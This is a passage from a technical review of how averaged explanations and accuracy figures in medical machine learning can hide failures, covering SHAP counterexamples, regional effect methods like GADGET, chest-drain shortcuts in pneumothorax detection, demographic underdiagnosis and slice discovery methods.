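*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) found that models using gene activity gave different lists of important genes even when their accuracy was almost the same. In a simulation, duplicating one informative signal was enough to produce such differences. When the researchers compressed the real data into uncorrelated combinations of genes, the models no longer fell into separate groups with different explanations.

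The method of filling in missing inputs also changes how the average divides credit. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* gives an example in which the model's output is 2*X*₁ + *X*₃. The model ignores *X*₂, which has a correlation of 0.8 with *X*₁. The scores divide up the variance of the predictions:

| Input | Marginal approach | Conditional approach |
|---|---|---|
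| *X*₁ | 4.00 | 2.72 |
| *X*₂ (unused) | 0 | 1.28 |
| *X*₃ | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both columns are correct because the two approaches answer different questions. A reader cannot interpret the bar for *X*₂ without knowing which approach the analyst used.

### When an input scores zero but still matters

Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an example with two inputs, in which the first input matters even though it always scores zero. All real combinations of the two inputs lie on a ring. The model's outputs for impossible combinations, off the ring, cancel the first input's effect in the score.

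They found the example with a linear program, a standard optimisation method. This works because SHAP values are weighted sums of the model's outputs, and the weights are fixed. The program constrained the SHAP values on the ring to be zero and searched for outputs that still depended on the input.

Suppose two blood tests, A and B, can each be low, normal or high, and every real patient has exactly one abnormal result. This gives four kinds of patient, which are equally common. The table shows the model's predicted risk for each combination of results, with brackets around combinations that never occur.

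| | B low | B normal | B high |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low | (0.70) | 0.30 | (0.70) |
| A normal | 0.40 | (0.40) | 0.40 |
| A high | (0.10) | 0.50 | (0.10) |

Among real patients, the risk depends only on test A. A patient with a high A and a normal B has a risk of 0.50, compared with a mean of 0.40. If SHAP reveals A first, it fills in B from all patients, half of whom have an abnormal B. The model predicts a risk of 0.10 for a high A and an abnormal B, so the expected risk becomes 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.30, and A's step is −0.10. If SHAP reveals B first, the expected risk stays at 0.40, and revealing A then raises it to 0.50, a step of +0.10. SHAP averages the two steps, so A's SHAP value is zero.

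SHAP therefore attributes the whole difference from the mean to test B, which is normal in this patient. Test A also has a SHAP value of zero for the other three kinds of patient. If a developer dropped test A, the model could do no better than predict 0.40 for everyone.

Researchers use these scores to choose inputs for closer study. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list a study of ageing that used the scores to pick the top 20 of 48 biological measurements. Another study, which predicted alcohol misuse from brain images, counted an input as significant if its score was at least twice the average.

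Their first theorem concerns the extended support, which contains every combination of the values that inputs take individually, even if the combination is impossible. An input's SHAP value is zero throughout the extended support if and only if the model's output there does not depend on that input. In the blood test example, the extended support is the whole table, and A's SHAP value is either +0.20 or −0.20 in each of the four corners.

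Shuffling each column separately fixes the problem because it samples from the extended support. In the example, it raises A's mean absolute SHAP value from 0 to 0.05, the same as B's.

Another theorem covers small but nonzero scores for models with *d* inputs and outputs between 0 and 1. If an input's score on the shuffled data is at most ε, then some function that does not use the input matches the model's outputs on such data with a mean squared difference below *d*²ε. With 10 inputs and a score of 0.0001, this limit is 0.01, equivalent to a typical difference of 0.10 in predicted risk. With 79 inputs and the same score, the limit is 0.62, which is uninformative because predicting 0.5 for everyone already guarantees a mean squared difference of at most 0.25. The actual difference may be much smaller than the limit, but the theorem guarantees little for models with many inputs.

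In the blood test example, half the shuffled rows describe impossible patients, with two abnormal results or none, so a high score does not prove that the input matters for real patients. The guarantee has the same weakness, because an error that is small on average over the shuffled rows could be larger among real patients.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that better methods exist for eliminating inputs, and offer shuffling as a correction for people who already use SHAP this way. They built their counterexamples deliberately and do not show how often ordinary training produces such models. Deliberate concealment is also a risk, and they cite earlier work that used SHAP's reliance on impossible cases to make an unfair algorithm look fair.

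### Splitting the data where effects differ

Regional effect methods search for groups in which an average describes the members well. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, call the loss of information "aggregation bias" and propose a method named GADGET to reduce it. With individual curves, it works as follows:

1. Compute every patient's curve for each input, adjusted so that only differences in shape count.
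2. For each possible way to split the patients in two, such as by age, measure how much the curves still vary within the two groups.
3. Choose the split that reduces this variation most.
4. Repeat within each group until further splits bring little improvement.

In the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues, a single split at *X*₃ = 0 would separate the rising curves from the falling ones.

Herbinger and colleagues also applied GADGET to a model of COMPAS, a commercial score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. They trained the model on data from 3,373 defendants. On average, the model predicted only slightly higher risk for African-American than for white defendants, and for women than for men. GADGET split the defendants by age and then by number of previous crimes, which removed 86% of the variation caused by interactions. The differences by ethnicity and sex were small for older defendants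 with few previous crimes and for younger ones with many, but larger in the other two groups. An auditor who saw only the average curves could have missed this possible bias.

Strong correlation between inputs can make GADGET split on the wrong input. In a simulation with a neural network and two inputs correlated at 0.9, its first split was on the wrong input in 30% of runs when it used partial dependence, but in none when it used accumulated local effects. Accumulated local effects are curves calculated by changing an input only slightly from each case's real value, which avoids most impossible cases.

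SHAP values can hide interactions among three or more inputs, because SHAP divides each interaction among all the inputs involved. In one simulation, GADGET made the correct second-level splits in only 10% of runs when the researchers computed SHAP values once, and in 87% when they recomputed the values within each group.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) splits the data into regions to make different explanation methods agree. Partial dependence averages over an interaction, SHAP divides it among the inputs involved, and permutation importance counts the whole interaction for each of them. These differences disappear in a region without interactions. In bicycle-rental data, three levels of splitting reduced the disagreement due to interactions to 3–6% of its original size.

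Both methods work best when effects differ sharply between a few groups. If potassium's effect grew gradually as kidney function declined, the methods might need many groups to describe it. GRANITE also has a minimum group size, 20 cases by default, so it could isolate the 50 dialysis patients but not a group of 10.

*Regional Explanations* (2026) instead groups cases in which the same inputs are important, even if the cases are otherwise dissimilar. It measures an input's importance by how much the prediction error changes without it. Dialysis patients could form a group this way because potassium matters so much for all of them. Someone would still have to work out what the members of each group have in common, whereas GADGET and GRANITE define each group by a readable rule.

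### How precise is an importance score?

An importance score is an estimate that depends on which patients are in the data. If the model is fixed and the SHAP values are exact, the score's standard error is the standard deviation of the absolute SHAP values divided by the square root of the number of patients. If every patient in the dialysis example has exactly their group's score, the standard error for potassium is 0.002. The 95% confidence interval for potassium runs from about 0.021 to 0.028, well below age's score of 0.04, so the overall ranking is statistically secure even though it is wrong for every dialysis patient.

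Reporting by group widens the intervals. If the absolute SHAP values of the 50 dialysis patients had a standard deviation of 0.15, the interval for their score would run from 0.26 to 0.34. Explaining only a sample of patients to save computing time is even riskier, because a random 50 of the 1,000 would have about a 7% chance of including no dialysis patients.

These intervals treat the model as fixed, so they leave out uncertainty about the model itself, as *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) points out. *φ-Table* (2025) lists further sources of variation, including the choice of background patients and the random draws used to approximate SHAP values.

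Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, construct confidence intervals for an input's importance in the true relationship between the inputs and the outcome. They report that no such intervals previously existed for the mean absolute SHAP value, despite its popularity.

The plain average is unreliable for this purpose because the model's errors carry over into the SHAP values. An irrelevant input may receive small accidental SHAP values, which count as importance whether they are positive or negative. This would not matter if the model's error shrank faster than 1/√*n* as the number of patients *n* grew, but that is generally impossible. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore add two correction terms, one for errors in the predictions and one for errors in the SHAP values.

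The absolute value |φ| causes another difficulty because its graph has a sharp corner at zero, where the standard theory fails. The method replaces |φ| with |φ| × tanh(β|φ|), a smooth curve that nearly matches it except near zero, and increases β as the sample grows. The calculated interval can be too narrow for inputs that are irrelevant to everyone, so the method also sets a minimum width.

The intervals are valid for large samples, but only if every combination of values that SHAP creates by mixing patients' data could occur in a real patient. Medical data often violate this condition, as in the earlier example of mean and systolic blood pressure.

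*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* provides confidence intervals for a conditional version of SAGE. In simulations with 500 cases and independent inputs, its 95% intervals contained the true score between 91% and 96% of the time. For two inputs correlated at 0.9, coverage fell to 73% and 68%, and larger samples did not fix this. For inputs this strongly correlated, the paper recommends either reporting one score for the group or estimating the standard error by resampling the data.

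## Which failures have good averages hidden?

Accuracy figures are averages, so like average explanations, they can hide a group of patients for whom the model fails. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease. A model flags 95% of the 900 with a common form and 50% of the 100 with a rare form. It finds 855 + 50 = 905 patients, so its overall sensitivity is 90.5%. A hospital that saw only this figure would not know that the model misses half of the patients with the rare form.

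The same figure could conceal a worse failure. The model misses 95 patients in total, and if all of them had the rare form, its sensitivity for that form would be only 5%. In general, if the overall sensitivity is *s* and a group makes up a share *p* of the patients with the disease, the group's sensitivity can be as low as

1 − (1 − *s*) / *p*

or zero if this is negative. With an overall sensitivity of 0.905, the model could miss every patient in any group smaller than 9.5%.

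### Chest drains and hip fractures

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named the problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Hidden stratification occurs when one label contains unlabelled subgroups on which a model performs very differently.

The main example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The model was a neural network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed its errors, noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain, and then labelled the test images by whether they showed one. The table includes the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease.

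| Patients with pneumothorax | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Patients without a drain are in danger, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill. A doctor has already diagnosed the others and started treatment. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so the overall performance figure mostly describes patients who no longer need the model.

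That 80% may be too high. If all three AUROCs use the same patients without pneumothorax, the overall AUROC is a weighted average of the other two, and a share of 80% would make it 0.91, higher than reported. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) uses labels that put the share at 63% in the collection's standard test set, which would make the overall AUROC 0.88. The gap between the two subgroups is large either way.

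Chest drains can greatly raise a model's score. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight large image models on another collection, SIIM-ACR, in which 74% of patients with pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 11% of those without. A program that detected only drains would therefore have an AUROC of 0.81. Its AUROC would be 0.94 for distinguishing pneumothorax patients with a drain from all patients without pneumothorax, but 0.44, worse than guessing, for pneumothorax patients without a drain. A simple classifier using the eight models' features scored between 0.87 and 0.96 overall, depending on the model, and the researchers concluded that the models partly relied on the drains.

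Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap for a classifier built on MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and reports: 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But their counts suggest that they compared patients who had drains only with each other. A drain cannot help tell those patients apart, so the small gap does not show that the classifier ignores drains. Their drain labels for patients without pneumothorax were also unreliable, because another network had produced them. Three of the five images they inspected contained a drain that the label had missed.

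The second example in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a network for detecting hip fractures, involves no shortcut. The network had an AUROC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but its sensitivity was 90.0% for the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% for the 81 cervical ones, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. About 7 of the roughly 12 fractures it missed were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total.

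A hidden subgroup can also be large. A network that sorts X-rays of bones and joints into normal and abnormal had an AUROC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal implants and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Degenerative disease was more common than implants or fractures, but the original labels marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal, so the network learned from contradictory examples. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues think this failure would rarely harm anyone, because the disease is seldom urgent.

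Some failing subgroups have no clinical name. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) used an automated search and found that accuracy varied between groups of X-rays with different balances of coarse and fine detail.

### What a heat map could have shown

A faithful attribution map for one patient with a drain would highlight the drain, but a viewer might dismiss this as an oddity of that image. If the drain stood out in most patients whom the model flagged for pneumothorax, it would be clear that the model had partly learned to recognise the treatment. A disease-level explanation could therefore have given a warning before anyone compared accuracy with and without drains.

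Averaging the attribution maps across patients could hide a pneumothorax model's reliance on chest drains. Drains enter on the left or the right, at different heights, and follow different paths. Suppose the drain receives 60% of the attribution in every patient who has one, but is equally likely to lie in any of 20 regions. It then adds only 3% of the total attribution to each region of those patients' average map. The map would show a faint glow along the sides of both lungs, where a radiologist would also look for a pneumothorax, so it might even be reassuring.

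Researchers could instead outline the drain in each image, measure its share of the attribution, and average those shares. This would give the full 60% for patients with drains. It works for the same reason as averaging an ECG by segment, but researchers first have to suspect that the model is using the drain. Starting by looking through a few dozen individual maps before averaging them would take less work.

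Average attribution maps can be similar across patient groups even when a model's sensitivity differs between them. In *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, Djoumessi and Berens (2026) trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in photographs of the eye. Its sensitivity was 77% for patients of Indian origin and 54% for Caucasian patients. The researchers averaged the attribution maps for each of five ethnic groups and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. The groups' average scores were between 0.89 and 0.92 with one attribution method and between 0.85 and 0.88 with the other.

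These averages were unlikely to reveal the problem because they included only correctly classified images, which left out nearly half of the Caucasian patients' images with the disease. With the first method, individual maps also had a similarity of only 0.53 to 0.57 to their own group's average. The high similarity between groups may therefore come partly from averaging, which smooths out differences between individual eyes.

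Differences in severity probably explain some of the sensitivity gap. The mildest grade, which is the hardest to see, made up 46% of the diseased images from Caucasian patients and 31% of those from patients of Indian origin. Severity cannot explain all of the gap, because the share was 49% among Asian patients, for whom sensitivity was 68%.

### Two models that never found a collapsed lung

Average accuracy can also hide a model's failure on a whole diagnosis. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested five models that take an image and a question and answer in text. The 6,048 yes-or-no questions covered seven findings on X-rays from ChestX-ray14. For each finding, 432 images had it and 432 did not, with equal numbers from each combination of sex and age band. Each model had to give an answer and a brief explanation.

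One model, MedVLM-R1, answered no to nearly everything. The table gives the sensitivity of the other four.

| Finding | MedGemma | Lingshu | HuatuoGPT-Vision | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (airless lung tissue) | 95% | 63% | 48% | 2% |
| Enlarged heart | 74% | 51% | 12% | 29% |
| Effusion (fluid around the lung) | 79% | 70% | 1% | 0% |
| Infiltration | 60% | 59% | 64% | 40% |
| Mass | 46% | 62% | 1% | 3% |
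| Nodule | 43% | 54% | 0% | 1% |
| Pneumothorax | 38% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy over all questions | 70% | 62% | 53% | 52% |

HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL missed all 432 pneumothoraces, but their explanations were fluent and specific. HuatuoGPT-Vision often described the lungs as well expanded, and Qwen2.5-VL described the sign of a collapsed lung but reported it as absent. The explanations contained no expressions of doubt, so a clinician reading them could not have told these answers from correct ones.

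The averages for these two models were not good, since guessing would score 50%. MedGemma is a better example of a good average hiding failures. It had the highest accuracy, but it missed most pneumothoraces and wrongly reported atelectasis in 68% of the images without it. The average would hide much more on ordinary data, where positive cases are rarer. For example, only about 5% of the images in ChestX-ray14 have the pneumothorax label. Accuracy hid the ECG network's failures on ST elevation in the same way.

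Kale and Bajwa checked several other explanations for the zeros:

- **Wording.** Qwen2.5-VL found no pneumothorax with any of four prompts. When HuatuoGPT-Vision had to answer in one word, its sensitivity rose to 79% for nodules but only 6% for pneumothorax. Its false alarms for nodules rose by about as much.
- **Resolution.** Both models still missed all 100 pneumothoraces in a sample of images at the original resolution.
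- **Size of the model.** A version of Qwen2.5-VL with ten times as many parameters found 19 of the 432. A larger MedGemma improved from 38% to 57%.
- **Labels.** The labels in ChestX-ray14 come from software that reads radiology reports. The researchers repeated the test on 432 images from SIIM-ACR in which radiologists had outlined the pneumothorax. Both models again found none, even among the 144 largest.

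The failure is not inevitable for this type of model. Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision are both medical versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and Lingshu detected 86% of the pneumothoraces in SIIM-ACR. All the models in the study are openly available and most are small, so the results do not show how the strongest commercial models would perform.

The researchers then tested whether the missing diagnosis was represented inside the models. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the true label from a model's internal numbers at the moment it answers. The table gives each probe's AUROC.

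| Images | Lingshu | HuatuoGPT-Vision | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| ChestX-ray14, no drain in the pneumothorax images | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| SIIM-ACR | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Kale and Bajwa conclude that the two failing models represent pneumothorax internally but suppress it in their answers. They rely mainly on SIIM-ACR, where a radiologist's outline shows that the lung was still collapsed. But the probe could still be using chest tubes, which are present in most of that collection's pneumothorax cases, according to counts in Li, Dapamede and colleagues' study. Detecting tubes alone would give an AUROC of about 0.81, higher than either failing model's probe achieved. On images without chest tubes, both probes did worse than guessing, although this test had only 92 images with pneumothorax.

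Removing the direction that represents drains from the model's internal representation changed the AUROC by no more than 0.067, which is some evidence that the probe does not rely only on drains. Still, it is unclear how much of the signal it recovers comes from the collapsed lung and how much from other things that accompany pneumothorax. Testing the probe on SIIM-ACR images without drains would help settle this.

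### Gaps between demographic groups

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on three collections of chest X-rays and on all three combined (707,626 images). The average AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.86. They then measured how often the networks wrongly labelled ill patients "no finding", an error they call underdiagnosis. If a hospital used such a network to decide who is seen first, these patients would wait longer.

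In the collection from a Boston hospital, underdiagnosis was more common among women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients with Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in the Stanford collection and the combined one. In ChestX-ray14, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, but the rate for patients over 80 was based on very few images.

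The same groups were less likely to be wrongly labelled as ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that random errors would have increased both kinds of mistake, so the networks must be selectively underdiagnosing these patients.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, object that differences between the groups' patients could also produce this pattern. In the Stanford data, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. A network that learns this will tend to give younger women higher scores for "no finding". If the same threshold is used for everyone, the network will then wrongly clear more of the younger women who are ill and wrongly flag fewer of those who are healthy.

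Differences in severity can have a similar effect. Suppose a model detects 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones in every group of patients. Its sensitivity is 88% in a group where 80% of cases are severe, but 74% in a group where only 40% are. This gap of 14 percentage points appears even though the model is equally sensitive for patients with the same severity in both groups. The gap matters because patients in the second group face a higher risk of a missed diagnosis, but retraining the model on more patients from that group might not close it.

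Biased labels are a harder problem. If doctors have overlooked disease in one group, some of its ill patients are labelled "no finding". On those patients, a model that has learned the doctors' bias will appear more accurate than one that correctly flags the disease. Bernhardt and colleagues note that it is impossible to tell the two models apart using test data with the same bias, and that the remedy is to have experts relabel the images.

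Research from 2025 and 2026 has clarified part of this dispute. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues separated two sources of unequal errors. A model may be worse at telling ill from healthy patients in one group, which lowers that group's AUROC. Or it may do this equally well in both groups but give one group higher scores, so a shared threshold produces more false alarms and fewer missed cases in that group. They tested 117 chest X-ray models, one for each combination of 13 findings and nine image networks. The table shows the differences by race.

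| | All hospitals together | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant difference in AUROC | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Models with a significant difference in false alarms | 117 | 107 | 54 |
| Median difference in false alarms per 100 images without the finding | 21 | 12 | 6 |

Pooling data from the two hospitals produced differences in AUROC between racial groups that were not significant within either hospital, because the hospitals had different racial mixes. Within the Boston hospital, the group with the fewest false alarms often had the most missed cases. Among patients under 40, the typical model detected 50% of findings in Hispanic patients, with 13 false alarms per 100 images, and 70% in White patients, with 28 per 100.

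Training image networks on racially balanced data did not reduce the differences in false alarms, which suggests checking the threshold first. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test separate thresholds for each group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already warned against them because small groups have too few patients to set a threshold accurately and racial categories have unclear boundaries.

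AUROC may still differ across races despite the zeros in the table. In Boston, a difference had to exceed about 0.08 to be distinguishable from chance, and the typical observed difference was 0.06. The study also used simple classifiers on top of fixed image networks, and it could not detect bias in the labels. The evidence is clearer for age, since 64 of the 117 models had significant differences in AUROC between age groups within hospitals.

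Other recent results are harder to reconcile. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.853 for men and 0.798 for women in the Stanford data, but Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant difference by sex in the same data. Kale and Bajwa, who gave every group the same mix of findings, found no significant gap by sex or age, although two of their models were so inaccurate that there was little room for a gap.

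*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the model CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 Stanford images. The model was about as accurate as the radiologists for the three findings in the main comparison, but its sensitivity differed more between groups than theirs did. Because the radiologists read the same images, the comparison partly answers the objection about case mix. It does not rule out an effect of the threshold, and the subgroups were small. The published P values, some below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, are implausible for 666 images and probably reflect how many times the researchers resampled the data.

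### Explanations that fit some groups better

An explanation method, like a model, can perform worse for some groups than for others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested whether surrogates, simple models that imitate a complex one, have equal fidelity for different groups. One of their four datasets covered 21,139 intensive care patients, whose risk of death the models predicted from 49 inputs. Overall fidelity was above 85% for all the local explanations.

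The largest gap was outside medicine, for a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam. Local surrogates matched the network's predictions 21 percentage points less often in the worst-served racial group than on average. In the intensive care data, the gaps between men and women were mostly 1 to 2 points when the researchers compared yes-or-no predictions. They found a gap of 8 points when they used AUROC to compare how a logistic regression and the decision tree explaining it ranked patients. The regression flagged men and women at nearly equal rates, so a model that looks fair can still have an explanation that fits one sex better.

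Simpler explanations with fewer inputs often had larger gaps. Giving more weight to poorly explained cases, or balancing the groups, reduced the gaps in some datasets but did not remove them. The group with the worst explanations was not always the smallest.

SHAP had no gap when it used all the inputs because completeness guarantees perfect agreement on this test. The test therefore cannot detect whether SHAP values give a misleading account of how the model treats one group.

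*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) examined GradCAM attribution maps for 1,345 mammograms of cancers. Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many tumours do, so it can hide them. The highest point of the map fell on or within 5 millimetres of the cancer in 44% of images of dense breasts and 58% of the others. The average over all the images, about 51%, would hide this difference.

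Case mix also contributes to this gap. Maps locate calcifications, or clusters of tiny calcium specks, less well than solid lumps, and 59% of the cancers in dense breasts appeared as calcifications, compared with 32% in other breasts. Adjusting for this and other differences reduced the gap from 14 to 8 percentage points. The remaining gap was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

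A map that misses the cancer may still be faithful to the model. Jaheen filled in each cancer with the surrounding tissue and recorded how far the model's score fell. The score fell less in dense breasts, so the models relied less on the cancer there, and a correct map should show this. In a separate test of faithfulness, Jaheen replaced the pixels that the maps marked as most or least important and found no significant gaps between dense and other breasts after adjustment. The poorer maps for dense breasts may therefore partly reflect, accurately, the models' poorer performance there, with an AUROC of 0.755 compared with 0.820 for other breasts.

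## How can a failing subgroup be found when nobody has labelled it?

Comparing a model's accuracy on patients with and without chest drains is easy once someone has recorded who had one, but it is hard to know that drains are worth recording. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such a subgroup: label possible subtypes in advance, have an expert review the model's errors, or use an algorithm to sort the patients into groups.

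### Labels, error review and clustering

Specialists can list in advance the disease subtypes that a label covers and mark each one in the test data, without relabelling the much larger training set. This approach exposed the hip fracture network's weakness on subtle and cervical fractures. A professional body could publish a standard list, which would help hospitals compare products. But the approach misses any subtype that nobody thought to list, and new treatments can make a list out of date.

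In an error review, an expert looks for patterns in the model's mistakes, which is how the radiologist noticed the role of chest drains. The expert doesn't need a list of subgroups and only has to label the groups that look suspicious. However, the expert has to spot the pattern, which is hard if a rare subtype contributes only two or three of the errors.

For the third approach, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means, which divides cases into *k* clusters so that each case is closest to the centre of its own cluster. They took all the test images with a given label and clustered them by the numbers in the network's last internal layer, with *k* from 2 to 5. For each *k*, they picked the two clusters of more than 100 images whose error rates differed most. Of these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were furthest apart.

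| Subtype | Share of high-error cluster | Share of low-error cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Chest drain, among pneumothoraces | 17% | 84% |
| Metal implant, among abnormal limb X-rays | 29% | 26% |
| Degenerative disease, among abnormal limb X-rays | 12% | 8% |

A radiologist who saw the two pneumothorax clusters side by side would soon notice the drains. The limb clusters would have revealed almost nothing, even though the network was far better at recognising implants than degenerative disease. The minimum cluster size also meant that this procedure could never have isolated the 38 subtle hip fractures.

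### Slice discovery

Researchers call a group of cases with a common characteristic a slice, and the automated search for slices on which a model does badly is slice discovery. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, present a method with three steps:

1. **Embed.** A separate network, trained on images paired with text, converts each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images and phrases with similar meanings get similar embeddings.
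2. **Slice.** A statistical model sorts the images into groups whose members have similar embeddings, the same true label and the same prediction. One group might consist mainly of missed pneumothoraces that look alike.
3. **Describe.** The software averages the embeddings in a group, subtracts the average for the group's most common label, and selects the phrase closest to what remains.

In the second step, an image's fit to group *j* is

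P(*j*) × P(embedding | *j*) × [ P(label | *j*) × P(prediction | *j*) ]^γ

If γ is zero, errors don't affect the sorting. As γ rises, each group comes closer to containing a single type of error, but its images may have less in common.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with a known failing slice, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The failures came from rare subtypes, misleading correlations (like the one between drains and pneumothorax) or wrong labels. Domino found the slice in only 36% of settings, though this was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security.

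Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, extended Domino to radiology reports and metadata, the technical details stored with each X-ray. They trained classifiers to fail in three ways, then searched for each failure in test sets of 300 images. The table shows precision at 10, the share of the discovered slice's ten most typical images that belong to the failing subgroup.

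| Information used | Misleading correlation with tubes and lines | Too few side views in training | Wrong labels on frontal views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Metadata | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Images and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| No slicing, all errors pooled | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Metadata worked best for the side views because it records the view. Wrong labels were much harder to detect. Only three of the seven combinations of information tested did better than pooling all the errors. With metadata alone, more than half the runs produced no valid slice.

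The method also lists words that are more common in the reports or metadata of misclassified images than in those of correctly classified ones. These included "tube", "line" and "lateral", which clearly point to the cause. For the wrong labels, the word was "portable", which points to the cause only if the reader knows that portable machines usually take frontal X-rays.

### A search without planted failures

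In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) applied a simplified version of Domino to a model that detects an enlarged heart. Their dataset of 223,228 chest X-rays has unusually rich metadata. They did not use the true labels to form the groups, so the method can also assign new patients to a group when their diagnosis is unknown. They formed 15 groups using a tenth of the images and measured the model's accuracy on a different tenth.

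Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the discovered groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by metadata such as age, sex, race and view. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the search finds larger gaps than the usual analysis.

Part of that difference arises because the method also sorts patients by the model's predictions. A group containing only patients the model flagged would have 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity, however good the model was. The least accurate group came close, with 98% sensitivity and 2% specificity, so its 61% accuracy is essentially the share of its images that showed an enlarged heart.

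Other groups are more informative. In one that contained many men with a high body mass index, sensitivity was only 10%. The AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.86 overall, though this difference was not significant. Another low-accuracy group contained many patients with pacemakers. After the model was retrained to do better on that group, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on 200 images with pacemaker annotations. This gain could easily be due to chance.

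Some groups had no recognisable theme, and the results depended on the embedding network. None of the 15 groups was linked to lung disease with a general-purpose network, but four were with a network trained on biomedical images. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) also warns that discovered groups may be hard to interpret clinically. *LADDER* (2024) attributes incoherent slices to Domino's practice of directly clustering embeddings from outside the audited model. It instead starts from the audited model's own representation, and its precision at 10 on medical images was 50% higher than that of earlier methods.

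### Do networks discard the differences that matter?

Halimi and colleagues object to clustering images by a network's representations of them. Training makes these representations insensitive to differences in how an image was taken, such as noise or sharpness, so they may contain no sign of those differences even when the differences cause errors. For example, a network might represent a blurred X-ray of a small effusion in the same way as a clear X-ray of a healthy chest.

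The objection applies most strongly to methods that use the audited model's own representation. A table in *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen and colleagues, 2024) shows that many methods do, but Domino uses an outside network. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that outside embeddings raised precision at 10 by nearly 15 percentage points in tests on photographs. The advantage was much smaller for misleading correlations, presumably because a model has to represent a misleading cue, such as a chest drain, to rely on it.

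Outside embeddings retain at least the more visible differences in how images were acquired. In the study by Bissoto and colleagues, the discovered groups were linked more strongly to the view, the direction of the X-ray beam and the presence of medical devices than to patients' characteristics. Finer differences in noise or sharpness could be lost.

To capture those, Halimi and colleagues clustered the images by their frequencies, without using the network. A Fourier transform separates an image into coarse patterns and fine detail. The researchers recorded the average strength at each level of detail, which gives one curve per image, and grouped images with similarly shaped curves.

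They trained classifiers for three findings on X-rays from Stanford and tested them on images from Stanford and three other collections. As a control, they compared each set of clusters with random groups of the same sizes and with the same proportions of ill and healthy patients. AUROC consistently varied more between the frequency clusters than between the random groups, sometimes almost twice as much. Small random groups also differ by chance, so this larger variation is good evidence that the frequencies are related to accuracy.

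For effusion in ChestX-ray14, the overall AUROC was 0.835, and it stayed between 0.824 and 0.863 in groups defined by age, sex or view. In the worst frequency group, it was only 0.645. The "outliers", a pool of all clusters with fewer than ten images, have exactly the same reported AUROC. The worst group therefore seems to be this pool, whose images may have little in common except being unusual.

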